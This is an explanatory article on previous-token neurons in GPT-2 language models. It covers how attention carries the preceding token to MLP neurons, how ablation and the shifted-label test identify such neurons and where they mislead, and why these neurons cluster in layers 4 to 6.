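# Previous-token neurons and the limits of single-component ablation in language models

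## Background: how a model uses the preceding token, and what ablation measures

A previous-token neuron is a neuron in a language model whose activation depends mainly on the token just before the current one. Language models read and write text as tokens, each of which is a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) came across this type when they found a neuron that activated roughly if and only if the previous token contained a comma. They then reran their automatic tests for neurons that respond to the current token, with every label shifted by one position, and found many more previous-token neurons, most often in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers.

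Gurnee and colleagues found these previous-token neurons while looking for universal neurons, meaning neurons with a closely correlated counterpart in other copies of the same model. They compared five copies of GPT-2 that shared a design and training data but started from different random weights. Across 100 million tokens of text, only 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in one GPT-2 Medium model passed their threshold, which they call unprincipled. They show at least 25 universal previous-token neurons, so the type recurs across training runs.

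Gurnee and colleagues wrote, in a single sentence, that previous-token neurons illustrate "many potentially redundant paths of computations" and that this complicates ablation studies. Ablation means replacing a component's output with a value that lacks its normal information and measuring what changes. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain a model's behavior from its internal computations. They reported no ablation with this remark, and how serious the complication is depends on how information about one token reaches the position of the next.

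### The parts of a transformer

GPT-2 is a transformer, the design behind most current language models. It turns each input token into a vector (1,024 numbers in GPT-2 Medium) and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, a running vector that the model keeps at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the stream as a communication channel that each layer reads from and adds its result to.

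A layer has two parts, an attention layer and then an MLP layer (for multi-layer perceptron). Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the update for layer $\ell$ as

$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$. (The formulas leave out layer normalization, a rescaling of the vector before each read.) Because every step is an addition, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier attention heads and MLP layers have written. What a component writes stays there until a later one cancels it. A neuron in layer 5 can therefore read directly what a head in layer 0 wrote, whatever the layers in between have added.

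An attention layer consists of several heads that work in parallel, 16 of them in GPT-2 Medium. For a position $d$, a head computes a weight $A_{ds}$ for every position $s$ up to and including $d$; the weights are positive and sum to one. Writing $r_s$ for the stream at position $s$, the head then adds

$$o_d = W_O \sum_{s \le d} A_{ds}\, W_V\, r_s$$

to the stream at position $d$. The model learns the matrices $W_V$ and $W_O$ in training. The weights $A_{ds}$ determine which positions the information comes from, while the two matrices determine which part of it moves and in what form. Elhage and colleagues stress that these are separable: two heads can attend to the same position and copy different things from it. A head is also narrow. It typically works in 64 or 128 dimensions, far fewer than the stream has, so it can pass on only part of what the source position holds.

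The MLP layer consists of neurons, 4,096 to a layer in GPT-2 Medium. Each neuron has an input weight vector $w_{\text{in}}$, a number $b$ called the bias, and an output weight vector $w_{\text{out}}$. Given the stream $x$ at its position, it computes an activation and writes a multiple of its output vector:

$$a = \sigma(w_{\text{in}} \cdot x + b), \qquad \text{output} = a\, w_{\text{out}}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is a fixed nonlinear function. In the models Gurnee and colleagues studied, it is GeLU, $\sigma(z) = z\,\Phi(z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. GeLU returns nearly $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and nearly zero when $z$ is large and negative. In effect, the neuron measures how strongly the stream points along $w_{\text{in}}$, and the bias sets a threshold. Universal neurons usually have a large negative bias, so their activations are near zero on most tokens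 and large on a few.

### How the previous token reaches a neuron

The MLP runs separately at every position, and its only input is the stream at that position. If every attention head were removed from GPT-2, the stream at position $t$ would depend only on $t$ and the token there, at every layer. No choice of $w_{\text{in}}$ could then make the activation track the preceding token, except to the extent that the current token predicts it, as "Angeles" predicts "Los". Elhage and colleagues make the same point with a transformer that has no layers. It can predict the next token only from the current one, so the best it can do is reproduce the statistics of adjacent token pairs.

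So attention must first carry the preceding token's information to the current position. The component best suited to this is a previous-token head, an attention head that attends mostly to the position just before the current one and copies information from it. *Birth of a Transformer* (2023) describes an idealized version that attends by position alone, regardless of which token is there, and writes a remapped copy of that token's vector into the current position. Without the remapping, the copy would be hard to distinguish from the current token's own vector.

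Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a made-up example that is easy to follow. A model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head in the first layer copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer reads the mixture and raises the score of "Prize". If the head puts all of its weight one step back, the stream that the neuron reads is

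$$x = e_{\text{Peace}} + W_O W_V\, e_{\text{Nobel}},$$

with $e$ for a token's original vector. Put in some invented numbers: each of the two terms contributes 3 to $w_{\text{in}} \cdot x$, and the bias is −5. With both words in place the sum is 1 and the activation is about 0.84. With only one of them the sum is −2 and the activation is about −0.05, which is to say off.

That neuron responds to a pair of words. A previous-token neuron has input weights that make it respond mainly to the term copied from the preceding token and little to the current token's term. If "Nobel" contributed 6 through the head and the current token contributed nothing, the same neuron would activate after "Nobel" whatever word followed.

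Previous-token heads in trained models also attend to other positions. In a two-layer model without MLP layers, Elhage and colleagues found a first-layer head that attended mainly to the previous token, and to a lesser extent to the present token and the one two back. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, studied a four-layer model with 67 million parameters. Its clearest previous-token head placed only around 60% of its attention on the previous position, and many other heads also placed a substantial share there. Splitting the model's weight matrices into simpler pieces showed that one piece, spread over several heads, was responsible for much of this attention. Ablating it sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended there strongly.

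Bushnaq and colleagues found evidence, weak by their own account, that these heads are not copies of one another. The heads seemed to read from parts of the previous position's stream that overlapped very little, perhaps because several narrow heads together can carry more information than one. Attention to the same position is therefore not enough to show that heads are redundant, meaning that several routes can support the same computation.

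The 12-layer GPT-2 Small also has more than one previous-token head. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) treats two of them, heads 2.2 (layer 2, head 2) and 4.11 (layer 4, head 11), as parts of the mechanism the model uses to identify which of two people receives something. For example, the model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John". Both heads pass their output to induction heads, which are attention heads that continue a pattern from earlier in the text.

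*A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) describes how previous-token heads and induction heads work together. In a text of the form A B … A, a previous-token head in an early layer copies A into the residual stream at the position of B. When A appears again, the induction head attends to B's position, because A was copied there, and raises the score of B as the next token. Later attention heads and neurons both use the copied token, so removing a previous-token head takes it away from both.

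### What an ablation measures

Researchers measure the effect of an ablation using the model's output. After the last layer, the model converts the residual stream into a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. For a narrow task, researchers often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a rival. For ordinary text they can use the loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token. If that probability halves, the loss rises by about 0.69. The KL divergence, $\sum_i p_i \log (p_i / q_i)$, compares the intact model's whole distribution $p$ with the ablated model's distribution $q$, and is zero only when the two are identical.

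These measures can disagree. An ablation that improves the predictions on half of the tokens and spoils them on the other half may leave the average loss where it was, while the KL divergence registers both changes. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, likewise score an ablated model against the intact model's own predictions, on the ground that the aim is to interpret that model. They define the importance of a component $\mathcal{A}$ as the gap

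$$\Delta = \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}^{\setminus \mathcal{A}}) - \mathcal{P}(\mathcal{M}),$$

where $\mathcal{M}$ is the model, $\mathcal{M}^{\setminus \mathcal{A}}$ is the same model with only the value of $\mathcal{A}$ changed, and $\mathcal{P}$ is the expected loss on some chosen set of inputs. The component can be one neuron, one attention head or an entire layer. Its replacement value should carry no information about the input at hand; zero and the component's average are common choices, and the choice affects the result.

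Ablating a single neuron replaces its activation $a$ with a constant $c$, which changes the residual stream at that position by $(c - a)\,w_{\text{out}}$. Later layers then run as usual on the altered stream, so the measured effect on the output reflects both the loss of the neuron's contribution and any resulting changes in what those layers compute.

In the "Nobel Peace" example, ablating the head leaves the neuron with only "Peace" as input, which is not enough to reach its threshold, so the score of "Prize" falls. Ablating the neuron also lowers that score. The two experiments correctly identify both components, but they don't show which one moves a word and which one recognizes a pair.

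Researchers usually infer from results like these that a component matters for the behavior if the change is large and does not if the change is small. Some methods apply this rule automatically. Barez and colleagues describe one, ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery), which works backwards from the output through the connections between components. It replaces the signal on each connection in turn and deletes the connection if the effect on the output falls below a set threshold. The remaining connections count as the circuit, the part of the model responsible for the behavior.

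The second half of the inference, that a component is unimportant if ablating it changes little, is weaker. It holds in the "Nobel Peace" example because Heimersheim and Nanda stipulated that nothing else in the model matters, but they note that a real circuit is typically much messier.

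## How to identify a previous-token neuron

Gurnee and colleagues searched for previous-token neurons only among the universal neurons of one GPT-2 Medium model, meaning those with counterparts in other models. They tested whether the preceding token accounted for each neuron's activations. The test works on any neuron, and a previous-token neuron doesn't have to be universal. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things, and the researchers expected universal neurons to be more likely to respond to just one.

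### Selecting universal neurons

To compare neurons from two models, they ran both models on the same 100 million tokens and correlated the activations. The text came from the test portion of the Pile, a large and varied collection, in stretches of 512 tokens. They skipped padding, line breaks and the marker that opens each stretch. For neuron $i$ of model $a$ and neuron $j$ of model $m$, the Pearson correlation is

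$$\rho_{i,j}^{a,m} = \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[(v^i-\mu_i)(v^j-\mu_j)\right]}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j},$$

where $v^i$ is the list of neuron $i$'s activations over all tokens, and $\mu_i$ and $\sigma_i$ are their mean and standard deviation. A value of 1 means that the two neurons' activations rise and fall together on every token. For each neuron in model $a$, Gurnee and colleagues kept only the highest correlation with any neuron of the other model, in whatever layer.

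With 98,304 candidates to choose from, the best match can look good even if the other model has no true counterpart. They therefore computed a baseline. They multiplied the activations of each layer in the other model by a random matrix, which blends the layer's neurons in random proportions, and looked for the best match among the blends. The blends carry much the same information as the neurons do. If a blend matches as well as the best single neuron, the correlation reflects what the layer as a whole represents, and the individual neuron has no special role in it. The excess correlation is the best match minus this baseline, averaged over the other models:

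$$\varrho_i = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{m}\left(r_i^m - b_i^m\right).$$

The sum runs over the four other models. For each model $m$, $r_i^m$ is neuron $i$'s highest correlation with any neuron of that model, and $b_i^m$ is its highest correlation with any of the random blends. A neuron whose best matches average 0.80 against a baseline of 0.25 has an excess correlation of 0.55, which passes the threshold of 0.5. If its baseline were 0.40, its excess correlation would be 0.40 and it would fail. In total, 1,253 neurons passed.

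Averaging a neuron's correlations over four models could hide a missing counterpart in one of them, but this seems to be uncommon. Among the neurons that passed, the gap between the highest and lowest of the four correlations averaged 0.105.

The threshold matters more. In *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025) applied the same measure to five copies of GPT-2 Small, comparing them in pairs on 5 million tokens. At the last checkpoint they studied, 5.71% of neurons passed a threshold of 0.5, 11.33% passed 0.4, and 2.41% passed 0.6, so changing the threshold by 0.1 roughly doubles or halves the share. The choice of model has a comparable effect. Gurnee and colleagues found that 4.16% of neurons in GPT-2 Small passed at 0.5, compared with about 1.3% in both GPT-2 Medium and Pythia-160M, a small model from another family.

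In *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*, Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) match neurons without a threshold, counting two as a match if each is the other's most correlated partner. This rule produced very few matches in untrained networks, so chance alone doesn't explain the matches in trained ones. Across language models of roughly 100 million to 30 billion parameters, the number of matched neurons grew as a power of the total number of neurons, with an exponent between about 0.5 and 0.7. At an exponent of 0.6, a model with ten times as many neurons has only about four times as many matched ones. Screening by universality therefore discards a growing share of neurons as models get larger, including any previous-token neurons that have no match.

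Previous-token neurons are also difficult to compare across model families, which often split text into different tokens. "The previous token" may be a whole word in one model and the last fragment of that word in another. Gurnee and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing copies of one design, which share a vocabulary.

### The shifted-label test

After inspecting many universal neurons by hand, Gurnee and colleagues wrote several hundred automatic tests to sort them. Each test assigns every token in the text a label of 1 or 0. Some labels depend on the token's spelling, such as whether it contains a digit or is all in capitals. Others come from spaCy, a program that marks grammatical properties such as part of speech. A neuron's score on a test is the share of the variance in its activations that the label accounts for:

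$$1 - \frac{(1-\beta)\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=0) + \beta\,\sigma^2(v \mid y=1)}{\sigma^2(v)}.$$

In this formula, $v$ denotes the neuron's activations, $y$ the labels, $\beta$ the fraction of tokens labeled 1, and $\sigma^2$ the variance. The numerator is the variance that remains once the label is known. A score of 0 means that knowing the label does not reduce the variance on average, and a score of 1 means that the label determines the activation.

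To test whether a neuron responds to the previous token, researchers moved every label one position to the right and left everything else unchanged. In "On Monday, she left", the label for "contains a comma" normally marks the comma, but after the shift it marks "she". A high score on the shifted label means the neuron's activation at each position varies with a property of the token before it.

The idea came from the neuron they had found to activate after commas. The label "contains a comma" covers several tokens, since GPT-2 has tokens that combine a comma with other characters. A test for only the bare comma would have missed part of what this neuron responds to.

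An invented example shows how the score comes about. Suppose that 5% of tokens follow a comma. After a comma a neuron's activation has a mean of 2 and a variance of 0.25, and elsewhere it has a mean of 0 and a variance of 0.04. The variance that remains within the two groups is

$$0.95 \times 0.04 + 0.05 \times 0.25 = 0.0505.$$

The total variance also includes the spread between the two means, which is $\beta(1-\beta)$ times the squared difference, or $0.05 \times 0.95 \times 2^2 = 0.19$. The total is 0.2405 and the score is $1 - 0.0505/0.2405$, about 0.79.

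The variance-reduction score depends on the squared difference between the two means, so a neuron that is active everywhere except after commas can score as high as one that is active only after them. Comparing the two means distinguishes these cases. The score also depends on how common the label is. If the invented neuron responded in the same way to a token that precedes only 0.1% of positions, its score would fall to about 0.09. A ranking by variance reduction therefore favors neurons that respond to frequent tokens such as punctuation, and an equally reliable previous-token neuron for a rare word could be far down the list.

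A middling score can also mean that the label is too broad or too narrow. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) describes how to tell which using precision and recall. Precision is the share of the neuron's activations that fall on labeled tokens, and recall is the share of labeled tokens on which the neuron activates. High recall with low precision suggests that the neuron responds to something more general than the label, or to unrelated things as well. If the label is "previous token is a comma", the neuron may respond after any punctuation mark. High precision with low recall suggests that the neuron responds to something more specific, such as a comma that closes a quotation.

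### Correlation between neighboring tokens

A neuron can score well on a shifted label without responding to the previous token. Many tokens occur in predictable pairs, so a neuron that responds to the second token of a pair will usually be active after the first.

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 1 on "Angeles" and 0 everywhere else. If "Los" and "Angeles" are equally common in the text and 80% of the occurrences of "Angeles" follow "Los", the neuron's score on the shifted label "Los" is about 0.64. This is close to the score of the invented comma neuron, even though the previous token has no influence on this neuron's activation.

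Comparing shifted with unshifted labels exposes the mistake if the comparison includes the right labels. The neuron is inactive on "Los", so its score on the unshifted label "Los" is close to zero and doesn't reveal the problem. Its score on the unshifted label "Angeles" is 1, which does. In practice, this means running every unshifted test on each candidate to see whether any property of the current token accounts for the activations as well as the shifted label does.

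A more direct control is to hold the current token fixed and vary the one before it. On ordinary text, a researcher can do this by grouping positions by their current token and computing how much the previous token reduces the variance within each group. All the positions in the "Angeles" group have an activation of 1, so there is no variance for the previous token to explain. For a true comma neuron, activations should differ between positions after a comma and other positions in every group, whether the current token is "and", "the" or "she".

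Some tokens rarely appear without their usual preceding token, so ordinary text may not supply enough cases. Researchers can instead replace the previous token, keep the current one, and record the activation again. An implausible sequence may produce unusual activations in early layers that have little to do with the neuron's normal behavior, but using several plausible replacements reduces that risk.

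### Neurons that need a particular pair

A neuron may respond to the previous token only when a certain token follows it. The "Nobel Peace" neuron in the previous section was an example, and trained models have similar neurons. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* searched for them in the Pythia models using 21 compound words whose parts mean something different on their own, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each compound XY, it looked for neurons that were active on XY but inactive when X was followed by a different word and when Y was preceded by a different word. It found many individual neurons that made this distinction almost perfectly.

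On the shifted test, such a neuron's score depends on how often the pair occurs. If the neuron's activation is 1 on "security" after "social" and 0 elsewhere, its score on the shifted label "social" is roughly the share of occurrences of "social" that are followed by "security". If that share is 40%, the score is about 0.4. In a collection of documents on pensions, the share might be 90%, and it would then be hard to distinguish this neuron from a previous-token neuron for "social" using ordinary text.

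The unshifted labels are useful here too, because the neuron will also score on the unshifted label "security", roughly in proportion to how many occurrences of "security" follow "social". A neuron that responds only to the previous token should have no such second score beyond what the correlation between neighbors produces. Test sentences that vary both words give a clearer answer. The patterns are as follows, where W and Z stand for other words:

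| Text | Responds to previous token X | Responds to current token Y | Responds to the pair XY |
|---|---|---|---|
| X Y | active | active | active |
| X Z | active | inactive | inactive |
| W Y | inactive | active | inactive |

Real neurons may not fit one column exactly. For example, a previous-token neuron could have an activation of 3 on XY, 1 on XZ and 0 on WY, so that its activation also depends on the current token. Since the definition requires only that activation depend *mainly* on the previous token, researchers have to decide how much dependence on the current token to allow, and should report what they chose.

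The Pythia study also ran the pair neurons on a much wider range of text and found them active on a huge variety of unrelated word sequences. One neuron in the 70-million-parameter model responded to "prime factors" and "International Coven", among many others. In a sample of 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". Someone who looked only at those 20 passages would have mistaken it for a neuron specific to German spelling.

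Variance reduction helps with part of this problem because it uses every token in the sample. If the invented comma neuron were equally active on another 1% of tokens for an unrelated reason, its score would drop from 0.79 to about 0.67. Much rarer extra triggers would hardly change the score. To find them, a researcher has to read examples from the whole range of activations and from kinds of text where the neuron isn't expected to respond.

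### Longer context

A neuron may also appear to respond to the previous token when it responds to something further back. For example, a neuron might be active throughout lists of short items, such as "apples, pears, plums". About half the tokens in such a list follow a comma, so the neuron will have a positive score on the shifted comma label. But it responds to the list, and would probably stay inactive after a comma in a legal contract.

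The natural control is to remove context and see how much the neuron needs. Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron to Graph*, built this into an automatic procedure for describing neurons. For each neuron they started from the 20 passages in the training data that produced its strongest activations. In each passage they located the token with the highest activation, which they call the pivot, and cut away everything before it. Then they put the preceding tokens back one at a time, from right to left, and recomputed the activation on the pivot after each step. They stopped when it reached at least half of its value in the full passage:

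$$\frac{a(x_s \dots x_e)}{a(x_1 \dots x_e)} \ge 0.5,$$

where $x_e$ is the pivot, $x_s$ is the first token they kept, and $a$ is the neuron's activation on the last token of the sequence. They chose the figure of one half by trial.

A previous-token neuron should activate little on the pivot alone and reach most of its full activation when one preceding token is added. If the activation reaches half only after ten tokens, the neuron depends on something else. The full curve is more informative than the stopping point. Averaged over 100 neurons per layer, activation rose smoothly as the context grew, but in individual neurons it more often jumped. One neuron in layer 4 depended on the words "category: reptiles" and on the fragment "idae", which ends the scientific names of animal families. Its activation jumped each time the window grew to include another "idae".

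Cutting shows how much context is enough, but one token in a two-token window may not matter. Foote and colleagues replaced each remaining context token with padding and measured how far the activation on the pivot fell. A large fall means that the activation depends on that token. They then replaced the important tokens with likely substitutes from a second language model and kept the variants that still gave more than half of the activation. For the comma neuron, this last step would show whether a semicolon or a dash works as well as a comma.

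They tested the procedure on a six-layer model whose activation function encourages each neuron to respond to one thing. Even there, it described neurons in early layers better than those in late ones. When they used its output to predict activations in new passages, the average F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was 0.68 in the first layer and 0.37 in the last. A simple table of the current tokens that had activated each neuron scored 0.53 and 0.27, so much of the neurons' behavior clearly depends on context. Neurons in GPT-2 may be harder to describe because its activation function doesn't discourage polysemantic neurons. The procedure also relies on the 20 passages that activate a neuron most strongly, which is a weakness because such passages gave an incomplete picture in Pythia.

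Because GPT-2 encodes absolute positions, shortening a passage changes the tokens' positions as well as their context. Attention heads in models like GPT-2 also often put all their attention on the marker that opens a text. If the cut leaves the previous token in first place, the neuron may lose its input for reasons unrelated to the missing words. It is safer to keep the opening marker and replace the earlier tokens with unrelated text of the same length.

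### How n-gram detectors differ

In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) applied a stricter test to a related type of neuron. They looked for neurons that are active if and only if the text ends in one of a few n-grams (sequences of $n$ tokens). They studied the OPT models, which have 125 million to 66 billion parameters and use the ReLU activation function. ReLU returns exactly zero for any negative input, so each neuron is clearly either active or inactive on each token.

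For single tokens, they began with neurons for which one to five tokens cover at least 95% of the activations. Of those tokens, they kept those that activate the neuron at least 95% of the time. If the remaining tokens still cover at least 95% of the activations, the neuron counts as a token detector. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which respond to variants of one word. The rule for three-token sequences is the same, except that it allows up to 50 different sequences.

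Every n-gram in this scheme includes the current token. A neuron that activates after a comma is not a token detector, because the current token can be almost anything. It would also fail as a pair detector under a limit like the one for three-token sequences, because it activates on thousands of different pairs, such as "comma, and" and "comma, she". The neurons for "social security" are closer to what the method can find. A count of n-gram detectors in OPT is therefore little help in estimating how many previous-token neurons it has.

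The two-way 95% rule is still useful once the labels are shifted. GPT-2's activation function rarely gives an exact zero, so the rule needs a cut-off to define "active". If the cut-off is 1 and the invented comma neuron's activations are normally distributed in each group, the neuron is active on about 98% of the tokens that follow a comma and on almost none of the others, so it passes in both directions. It would still pass if only 0.1% of tokens followed the trigger, although its variance reduction was only 0.09 in that case. Variance reduction needs no cut-off and also captures gradual changes in activation. A neuron that passes the two-way rule but has low variance reduction probably responds to something rare. One that fails the rule but has high variance reduction may respond only loosely to the label, or may respond to other things as well.

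### Responding to a token and using it

These tests show what activates a neuron, but they don't show that the model uses the activation for anything that depends on the previous token. Voita and colleagues found that more than 80% of their token detectors write an output vector that points away from the tokens they detect, which helps remove the current token's identity from the residual stream. A neuron that responds to a preceding comma could likewise be passing that information on, erasing it, or doing something unrelated.

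In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) test the two claims separately. They took 300 neurons from GPT-2 XL for which GPT-4 had written explanations that scored at least 0.8 for how well they predicted activations. In the test of response, the neurons were active on 64% of the phrases that the explanations covered, and the explanations covered only half of the phrases that activated the neurons. These errors did not show up in the original scores partly because each score was based on ten passages, five with top activations and five chosen at random, and such a sample seldom includes the near misses that would prove an explanation wrong.

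To test whether the model uses the neurons, they chose tasks whose answer depends on the concept in the explanation, such as completing "The year after Y is" with the next year. They ran the model on a prompt with one year, replaced a single neuron's activation with its value from a prompt with another year, and checked whether the answer changed to match the second prompt. They found no evidence that the neurons carried the concept to the output.

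A previous-token neuron can be tested with two prompts that differ only in the previous token and lead the model to different predictions. If swapping the neuron's activation between the prompts moves each prediction toward the other prompt's answer, the model uses the neuron to convey what the previous token was. If the predictions don't move, the result is harder to interpret, because other neurons may still carry information about the original token.

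Nandan and colleagues found that zeroing all universal neurons at once changed GPT-2 Small's predictions far more than zeroing non-universal ones, so the model evidently uses some of them. They ablated the neurons by layer or all together, and list ablating separate families as future work.

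## Where previous-token neurons sit in the network

Gurnee and colleagues found previous-token neurons most often in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Medium. The model has 24 layers, numbered from 0, so this range runs from about 17% to 29% of the way through the network. Calling these "middle layers" is imprecise, because the midpoint lies between layers 11 and 12.

The range describes only neurons that passed the universality filter. If, for example, previous-token neurons in layer 2 have weaker counterparts in other training runs than those in layer 5, more of the layer 2 neurons would fail the filter, and the type would look more concentrated than it is.

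The range probably holds across training runs, though. Gurnee and colleagues took the neurons in each layer of one GPT-2 Medium model and recorded which layers held their most correlated neurons in the other four copies. The best matches tended to lie at similar depths, so a previous-token neuron in layer 5 of one copy likely has its counterpart near layer 5 in another.

### Comparison with other neuron families

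Unigram neurons, which activate on a particular current token, were the most common type in the study and appear mainly in the first two layers. Many have near duplicates that sometimes respond differently to variants of the same word. A common word such as "on" has up to four tokens, depending on capitalization and whether a space comes first. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the original token vectors lack some of this detail and that unigram neurons add it.

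Position neurons, whose activation depends on how far into the text a token is, cluster in layers 0 to 2. The examples shown come from GPT-2 Small, which has 12 layers, so these three make up a quarter of the network. Relative to network depth, position neurons therefore extend nearly as far as the previous-token neurons in GPT-2 Medium.

The search for prediction and suppression neurons used output weights instead of activations. Multiplying a neuron's output vector by the matrix that converts the final residual stream into logits approximates the neuron's direct effect on each token's logit. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small set of related tokens, such as the years from 1700 to 2050, and leaves most others nearly unchanged. A suppression neuron lowers the logits of a similar set. In all five copies of GPT-2 Medium, prediction neurons became more common from about halfway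 through the network, and suppression neurons outnumbered them at the very end.

| Family | Defining property | Where it is most common |
|---|---|---|
| Unigram | activates on a particular current token | first two layers |
| Position | activation depends on position in the text | layers 0 to 2 (examples from GPT-2 Small) |
| Previous-token | activation depends mainly on the preceding token | layers 4 to 6 of 24 |
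| Syntax | activates on a grammatical property, such as negation | no particular depth |
| Prediction | raises the logits of a related set of tokens | increasingly from about halfway |
| Suppression | lowers the logits of a related set of tokens | last few layers |

Syntax neurons passed the same universality filter but were not concentrated at any depth, so the filter alone evidently doesn't restrict every neuron family to a narrow range of layers.

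The families can also overlap, since some are defined by what activates a neuron and others by what it writes. A neuron in layer 20 could activate after a comma and raise the logits of conjunctions, which would make it both a previous-token neuron and a prediction neuron.

### Why previous-token neurons are not in the first layers

The natural explanation for this order is that previous-token neurons, unlike unigram and position neurons, have to wait for attention to supply their input.

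The need for an attention step can't by itself account for a delay of about four layers. In GPT-2, each layer's attention runs before its MLP, so a head in layer 0 could supply a neuron in the same layer with the preceding token. In the Pythia models, attention and MLP run in parallel within each layer, so the first MLP depends only on the current token, as Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) point out in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*. Even there, the need for attention explains a delay of only one layer.

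How a model encodes position may explain more of it. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) studied detokenization, the process by which models assemble a word from several tokens. They artificially split single-token words in two and compared, near the end of the network, the residual stream at the second piece with the one the intact word produces. In Llama 2-7B, which has 32 layers, the split "po" + "or" had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with "poor", while "err" + "or" reached only 0.48 with "error".

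Both splits end in "or", so any difference between them at that position must come from the first piece through attention. Busigin and Pinter copied one attention layer's output at "or" from the successful run into the failed one and measured how far the final stream moved toward "poor". They did this for 6,409 such pairs. Copying the attention output of layer 1, the second layer, closed 53% of the gap on average, while copying any earlier component had no effect.

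They also used pairs of words that share their first piece, such as "folder" ("fo" + "lder") and "food" ("fo" + "od"). Here, copying layer 1's attention output closed only 1% of the gap, while copying its MLP output closed 53%. Attention brings in the first piece, and the MLP combines it with the second.

The same two steps occurred in all twelve models tested, but over different numbers of layers. Models with rotary position embeddings (RoPE), which make attention depend directly on the distance between two positions, took 1 to 5 layers to close 80% of the gap. Models with learned absolute positions, which GPT-2 uses, took 5 to 10, and the first piece's position remained an essential source of information through layers 5 to 8. No other property checked, including width, depth, parameter count and training data, separated the two groups.

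Busigin and Pinter suggest that a head in a RoPE model can find the preceding position in one step, while a model with absolute positions must first work out which position that is. This explanation fits all twelve models, but they have not tested it. It would also fit with previous-token neurons being most common in layers 4 to 6 of GPT-2 Medium, where the transfer is still under way.

In *From Tokens to Words*, Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a similar order in Llama 2-7B by measuring attention directly. In 5,571 two-token words, the second token attended strongly to the first in the first two or three layers, and this attention then fell by up to about 90%. The MLPs began to add a representation of the whole word around layers 3 and 4. For a given word, about 5% of layers had MLP outputs that carried this representation. When Kaplan and colleagues removed those outputs,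 the share of words they could recover from the residual stream fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number of MLP outputs at random had little or no effect.

These experiments examined words split into several tokens, but previous-token neurons often respond to a token outside the current word, such as a comma before it. In Busigin and Pinter's control with ordinary sequences such as "the cat" and "a cat", copying layer 1's attention output closed 6.2% of the gap, compared with 50.8% for split words. Kaplan and colleagues found that single-token words attend to the preceding token less than word endings do in the first layers, but more in later ones. Transfer across word boundaries therefore seems to be weaker at first and to continue through more layers, which could also make previous-token neurons more common after the first few layers.

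Another possible reason is how the type is defined. In the earliest layers, the current token's vector makes up much of the residual stream, so a neuron that reads the previous token there may also respond to the current one, which would lower its score on the shifted-label test. No experiment has separated this explanation from the one based on position encoding.

### How long the information remains available

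Previous-token neurons could become rarer after layer 6 because information about the previous token has faded from the residual stream. In *Token Erasure as a Footprint of Implicit Vocabulary Items in LLMs*, Feucht, Atkinson and colleagues (2024) measured how long this information lasts in Llama-2-7b and Llama-3-8b. At every layer, they trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a nearby token from the residual stream at one position. If the probe for the previous token is accurate at a given layer, the residual stream there still contains that token in an easily readable form.

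On ordinary text, the probes' accuracy for the previous and current tokens declined gradually with depth, but at the last token of a multi-token word or name, it dropped sharply in the early layers. At "Wars" in "Star Wars", for example, the probes soon became much less accurate at identifying both "Star" and "Wars". Feucht and colleagues call this token erasure, and suspect that the model overwrites the separate tokens when it forms a representation of the whole name. They measured erasure as the drop in the probes' confidence between layers 1 and 9, choosing layer 9 based on the accuracy curves.

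The sharp drop did not occur at the first or middle tokens of names, which is evidence against the explanation that the probes saw too few names in training. For one-token names, accuracy on the previous token stayed near 100%.

Erasure would seldom affect a neuron that responds to a preceding comma, because the token after a comma usually starts a new word. A neuron that responds to the first piece of a common two-token word has fewer layers in which to detect that piece before information about it is erased. Feucht and colleagues tested only Llama models, but if GPT-2 behaves the same way, this loss alone wouldn't explain why the range ends at layer 6, at least for punctuation. The probes can also miss information that a linear classifier can't read.

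Models learn to discard information about their input. *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer* (2019) measured how well each layer's vectors preserve the identity of the current token by checking whether a vector's nearest neighbors came from the same word. In models trained on translation or next-token prediction, the vectors for "is", "are", "was" and "were" became mixed in later layers. In a model trained to fill in masked words, they became distinct again. An untrained network has no comparable pressure to discard its input. How quickly information about the previous token fades may therefore depend on how useful that token is for the training task, and information about a comma may last longer than information about a word fragment for that reason.

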